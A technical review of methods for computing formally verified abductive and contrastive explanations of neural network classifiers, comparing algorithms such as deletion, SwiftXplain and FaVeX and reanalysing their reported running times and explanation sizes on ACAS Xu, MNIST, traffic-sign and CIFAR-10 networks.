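As in the 2018 experiments, the order of the features determines which explanation the program finds and how large it is. Under l∞ with ε = 0.45, the running example has the dAXps {1} and {2, 3}. If deletion starts with feature 1, it can free that feature, because the margin falls by only 1.8, but it can then free neither of the others and returns {2, 3}. If it starts with features 2 and 3, it frees both and returns {1}. Freeing the features with little influence first uses up less of the margin, so more features can be freed.

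Wu and colleagues introduced such an order in VeriX. They set each pixel to zero or invert it, and rank the pixels by how much the network's confidence changes. Izza and colleagues use this order in SwiftXplain, after finding that it was faster to compute than a ranking from LIME and often gave smaller explanations. VeriX+ replaces it with a ranking that depends on ε. It lets one pixel at a time vary within the allowed distance, computes a lower bound on the score of the predicted class, and frees the pixels with the highest bounds first.

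The two parts of SwiftXplain benefit from opposite feature orders. Binary search frees features from the end of the list, so it works best when the unimportant ones are there. The disjunction check also tests features at the end of the list, but it succeeds only if they are needed.

### Contrastive explanations

To find a dCXp, the deletion algorithm works in the opposite direction. It starts with every feature free and tries to fix them one at a time. If the verifier still finds an adversarial example, the feature stays fixed. Otherwise, it becomes free again. In the running example with ε = 1 under l₁, fixing feature 1 removes all adversarial examples but fixing features 2 and 3 does not, so the dCXp is {1}.

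This algorithm needs an additional query at the start, with no features fixed, to check that the ball contains an adversarial example. Huang and Marques-Silva's published version lacks this query, so on a robust input it would return the full set of features, which is not a contrastive explanation. Izza and colleagues added the query.

The rule for timeouts must also be reversed. A contrastive explanation depends on an adversarial example that the verifier has found, so a timeout must count as "none found". The feature then stays free, and the result is still a weak dCXp.

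*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, which Izza and Marques-Silva wrote without Ignatiev in December 2024, adapts both binary search and SwiftXplain to this task. The parallel version, SwiftCXp, has a disjunction check that fixes each feature in T separately. If none of these queries produces an adversarial example, every feature in T belongs to the explanation. One line of SwiftCXp's printed pseudocode tests for the wrong answer from the verifier, but the accompanying text is correct.

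The paper also uses the initial query to narrow the search. The features that the first adversarial example changes already form a weak dCXp, so the algorithm can ignore all the others. This left between 49% and 72% of the pixels to examine on the MNIST networks, but 99% on the traffic-sign networks, where the adversarial examples changed almost every pixel.

### Listing explanations of both kinds

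A program has to list the explanations, not just compute one, to find out whether a given feature, such as an applicant's age, occurs in any of them. Izza and colleagues note that MARCO, an algorithm for listing the minimal causes of a contradiction in a logical formula, can list them because of the duality between dAXps and dCXps. Izza and Marques-Silva give the pseudocode in their December paper.

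MARCO uses a satisfiability solver to propose which features to fix and which to free, then makes one verifier query to look for an adversarial example. If there is one, the free features contain a dCXp. Otherwise the fixed features contain a dAXp. The algorithm reduces that set to a minimal one, reports it, and adds a constraint to avoid finding the same explanation again. After a dCXp, future proposals must fix at least one of its features, and after a dAXp, they must free at least one. When no proposal can satisfy all the constraints, the algorithm has found every dAXp and dCXp.

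For the running example under l∞ with ε = 1.5, a run could look like this:

| Free features | Adversarial example? | Explanation found | New constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | yes | dCXp {2, 3} | fix 2 or 3 |
| 1, 2 | yes | dCXp {1} | fix 1 |
| 2 | no | dAXp {1, 3} | free 1 or 3 |
| 3 | no | dAXp {1, 2} | free 1 or 2 |

Feature 1 must now be fixed, so the last two constraints require both features 2 and 3 to be free, which the first constraint forbids. The run has therefore found all four explanations.

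Images often have too many explanations to list them all. Izza and Marques-Silva stopped after 100 dCXps per image and scored each pixel by the share of these explanations that contained it. The scores depend on which 100 the solver found first.

They also describe a search for a smallest dCXp. The algorithm collects dAXps and computes a smallest set of features that hits all of them. If freeing this set allows an adversarial example, it is a smallest dCXp, because every dCXp hits every dAXp and so cannot be smaller. If not, the features outside the set contain a new dAXp, which the algorithm adds to the collection and repeats the search. Swapping the roles of dAXps and dCXps gives a search for a smallest dAXp.

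## How far the method scales

Deletion makes one query per feature, so Huang and Marques-Silva concluded in 2023 that computing an explanation should take about as long as one robustness check multiplied by the number of features. A single check can take exponential time in the worst case. *Logic-Based Explainability* warns against reading too much into such results, since the simplex algorithm and satisfiability solvers also take exponential time in the worst case but are usually fast in practice. Only measurements can show whether the same is true of robustness verifiers.

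The count of queries is correct, and it means that every improvement in verifiers also speeds up explanation. Multiplying that count by the time for one robustness check gives a less reliable estimate of the total time, because some checks take longer than others. A plain robustness check on an input that is not robust can stop at the first adversarial example. Explaining the same input requires a proof for every feature that is freed, and a proof usually takes longer than finding an example.

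### Five inputs and 300 units

The 2023 experiment used 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers describing an encounter with another aircraft and outputs one of five advisories. It has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers, whereas the 2018 method could handle about 20 units. Huang and Marques-Silva picked three random inputs per network and explained each at ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, using deletion and the verifier Marabou. This gave 135 explanations at each distance, with five queries per explanation and a limit of 4,800 seconds per query.

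Across the runs listed in their appendix, the median time is 27 seconds for ε = 0.05 and 494 seconds for ε = 0.1. Doubling the distance therefore made a typical explanation take 18 times as long, although the number of queries stayed at five. Individual runs took between 1.5 seconds and 4.8 hours.

Much of this variation depends on the size of the explanation. Short explanations, which are the most useful to people, take the longest to compute. At ε = 0.1, the 18 explanations with four or five features had a median time of 21 seconds, while the 13 single-feature explanations that involved no timeouts had a median of about 14 minutes. To keep a feature, the verifier only has to find an adversarial example, but freeing one requires a proof that none exists, and these proofs get harder as more features vary.

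At least one query timed out in 6 of the 135 explanations at ε = 0.05 and in 29 at ε = 0.1. In 16 of those 29, the number of timeouts equals the number of features in the explanation. The verifier had then found no adversarial example at all, and the correct explanation may be the empty set. A further 30 explanations at ε = 0.1, and 63 at ε = 0.05, were empty because the input was robust. A single query about the whole ball would have settled each of these. That leaves 76 explanations at ε = 0.1 and 66 at ε = 0.05 that are non-empty and certainly minimal. (One entry must be wrong. For one input to the network N2_9, the explanation is empty at ε = 0.1 but has two features at ε = 0.05, which is impossible because robustness in the larger ball implies robustness in the smaller one.)

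The experiment applied formal explanation to networks with more units than before, but not more inputs. The datasets in the 2018 tests had between 9 and 784 features, and even the smallest had more than ACAS Xu. At the median time of about 99 seconds per query for ε = 0.1, the 784 queries for a handwritten digit would take over 21 hours.

### Images, on 2 cores and on 60

In the KR paper, Izza and colleagues addressed the problem of scaling to many inputs. They trained three networks on MNIST digits and three on ten classes of traffic signs from the GTSRB collection, whose images have 1,024 pixels. The largest digit network had about 10,000 neurons, and the largest sign network had about 95,000. For each network they explained 25 random images, with a limit of four hours per explanation. They used MN-BaB as the verifier because Marabou did not scale to the larger networks. Deletion and binary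 search ran on 2 cores, one for the verifier and one for the main script, while SwiftXplain ran on 60 cores.

Times are averages in seconds. The values of ε and the times for binary search come from the appendix that Izza and colleagues added to the extended version. The last column is the core time reserved for SwiftXplain (60 times its running time) divided by the core time reserved for deletion (twice its running time).

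| Network | ε (l∞) | Pixels in explanation | Deletion | Binary search | SwiftXplain | Core time, SwiftXplain ÷ deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gtsrb-dense | 0.02 | 44% | 63.1 | 276.2 | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| gtsrb-convSmall | 0.003 | 31% | 65.1 | 242.8 | 16.2 | 7.5 |
| gtsrb-conv | 0.003 | 17% | over 4 hours | over 4 hours | 4,449.4 | – |
| mnist-denseSmall | 0.025 | 23% | 220.4 | 117.3 | 85.1 | 11.6 |
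| mnist-dense | 0.08 | 29% | 150.6 | 198.4 | 136.8 | 27.3 |
| mnist-convSmall | 0.08 | 15% | over 4 hours | over 4 hours | 5,132.8 | – |

SwiftXplain gave the shortest wait on every network. Where deletion also finished, SwiftXplain was between 1.1 and 5.2 times as fast. (Izza and colleagues write 4.5 for gtsrb-dense, but the times in their table give 5.2. They also write that on the traffic signs SwiftXplain needed 13.8% to 22.7% as many rounds as deletion needed queries, whereas the table gives 4% to 7%.)

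These are modest gains for thirty times as many cores. On gtsrb-dense, SwiftXplain replaced 1,024 successive queries with 54 parallel rounds, a 19-fold reduction. But an average round took 0.23 seconds and an average deletion query only 0.06, probably because a round often has to wait for its slowest query. The speedup was therefore only about fivefold. On mnist-dense, 183 rounds replaced 784 queries, but each round took about four times as long as a query, so the total time barely fell.

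Deletion used less total computation than SwiftXplain on all four networks where deletion finished. Someone with 60 cores and many traffic signs to explain could run deletion on 30 images at once and finish in about 63 seconds. SwiftXplain would explain about five images in that time. SwiftXplain is the better choice for a user waiting for one explanation.

The number of queries is a poor predictor of running time, even for a fixed network and a fixed ε. On mnist-denseSmall, binary search made more queries than deletion but took only about half as long, because its queries averaged 0.10 seconds and deletion's averaged 0.28. Many of binary search's queries leave most of the image free, and an adversarial example is probably easy to find in such a large region. On the same network, SwiftXplain with 60 cores was only 1.4 times as fast as binary search with 2.

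### The two convolutional networks

The KR paper's most impressive result is on gtsrb-conv and mnist-convSmall, where SwiftXplain explained all 25 images for each network. It took about 74 and 85 minutes on average, respectively, and at most 114 minutes. Deletion explained none of the images within four hours.

However, deletion was given only 8 core-hours (four hours on 2 cores), while SwiftXplain reserved about 74 core-hours per explanation on gtsrb-conv and 86 on mnist-convSmall. If each deletion query had taken as long as an average SwiftXplain round, about 96 seconds on gtsrb-conv and 99 on mnist-convSmall, deletion would have finished in roughly 27 and 21 hours. That is 55 and 43 core-hours, still less than SwiftXplain reserved. On this rough estimate, running queries in parallel cut the wait from about a day to little more than an hour but did not reduce the total computation.

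The guarantee for the traffic-sign network gtsrb-conv, the most prominent example of the method's scale, covers only images within a distance of 0.003 from the original. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, and an ordinary image file stores 256 levels of brightness, so the smallest possible change to a stored pixel is 1/255, or about 0.0039. If Izza and colleagues used this scale, the guarantee covers only changes too small to occur in a stored image. The digit networks had more meaningful distances, up to 0.08.

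It is also unclear how many of these explanations are minimal. Izza and colleagues report how many runs exceeded four hours, but not how many queries ended without an answer. Rounds on the two networks took suspiciously similar amounts of time on average, which would fit a limit of around 100 seconds per query, though the paper mentions none. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* lists the KR paper among those whose explanations for larger models are sufficient but not necessarily minimal.

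The explanations contained between 15% and 44% of the pixels, or 116 to 447 of them. The 2018 method kept about 64% for a digit, but its explanations held over the whole input space, which is a stronger guarantee. The percentages also can't be compared across the six networks, because ε differs. Some pixels may be included only because of the order in which the program tried to free them. In later tests by De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban on a small traffic-sign network with 100 ReLU units, explanations averaged 852 features with the VeriX order that Izza and colleagues had used, and 287 with De Palma and colleagues' own order.

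### What timeouts do to an explanation

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban presented those tests at the 2026 European Conference on Object-Oriented Programming, together with the FaVeX algorithm. They also tested networks so large that the verifier often stopped without a result. CNN-3 has 24,600 ReLU units. CNN-7 has 230,000 units and 17.2 million parameters, and comes from research on training networks to be provably robust. The verifier was OVAL, a branch-and-bound program, which ran on one graphics processor and 6 CPU cores with a limit of 60 seconds per query.

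They first followed the usual rule of keeping a feature in the explanation whenever its query timed out. For digits at ε = 0.25, an explanation for CNN-7 took about four hours to compute and contained 452 of the 784 pixels. For CIFAR-10 photographs at ε = 16/255, an explanation took about seven hours and contained 731 features. The verifier found no adversarial example for any of these features in either case, and each was kept only because its query timed out. The explanations are sufficient, as the theory guarantees, but the runs provide no evidence that any particular feature is needed. Nobody knows how much smaller the explanations would be with a verifier that always finished.

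FaVeX can instead label such features as unknown and let them vary in later queries. The other features are either invariant, meaning the verifier has proved that they can all vary together without changing the class, or counterfactual, meaning the verifier has found an adversarial example for them. The explanation consists of the counterfactual and unknown features.

The table compares the two rules, using FaVeX for both. The figures are averages over ten images for CNN-3 and only three for CNN-7.

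| Network and data | ε (l∞) | Usual rule: features | Usual rule: minutes | Three groups: counterfactual + unknown | Three groups: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, MNIST | 0.25 | 248 | 45 | 160 + 94 | 10 |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 461 | 150 | 210 + 252 | 19 |
| CNN-7, MNIST | 0.25 | 452 | 239 | 207 + 249 | 74 |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 731 | 425 | 467 + 266 | 109 |

The second rule was three to eight times as fast and made the explanations less than 3% larger. De Palma and colleagues say the counterfactual pixels of one digit show a readable change into another digit, but this is an impression from looking at the pictures, not a finding from a user study.

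### Where the speed-ups run out

FaVeX is fast mainly because it reuses information from earlier queries. Successive queries differ by only one or a few features, so it starts each search for an adversarial example at the point where the previous search came closest to changing the class, and varies only the newly freed features. A branch-and-bound verifier splits a hard query into cases according to whether a given ReLU unit is on or off, and FaVeX can also start the next query from the same cases.

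FaVeX is much faster than earlier methods on small networks. For a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLU units, it took an average of 30 seconds per explanation, compared with 477 for the binary search of VeriX+ and 688 for deletion. The gains were much smaller for CNN-7. FaVeX took 74 minutes on digits, compared with 133 for deletion, and 109 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 114.

Reusing the cases made computing explanations about 1.7 times as fast on the networks with 100 units, but had almost no effect on the larger CNN-3 and CNN-7. De Palma and colleagues suspect that with so many units, a split that helps with one query is unlikely to help with the next. Izza and colleagues had named the lack of such reuse as a limitation of their prototype and expected reuse to improve the running times. The later results suggest that it would help least on large networks, where running time matters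 most.

Two other recent methods avoid some of the exact queries. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues replace the network with a much smaller one, built so that any set of features that suffices for the small network also suffices for the original. If the small network is too crude to give a good explanation, the method enlarges it step by step. *FAME* keeps the original network but uses quick, approximate bounds on its output to free many features at once. These bounds can fail to show that a feature is unnecessary, so the explanation may not be minimal. *FAME* estimates how far the explanation is from a minimal one, using adversarial attacks and, optionally, a final pass with VeriX+. Both methods still guarantee sufficiency, and they save time by postponing or giving up exact minimality.

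The networks in these experiments are still small by current standards. De Palma and colleagues report a running time of around an hour per image for networks with tens of millions of parameters, and only for networks trained in a way that made them easier to verify. Their tests, like most in this field, cover only feedforward ReLU networks that classify images, and they think better verifiers are needed before other architectures can be explained at scale. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, from February 2026, also acknowledges that verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models.
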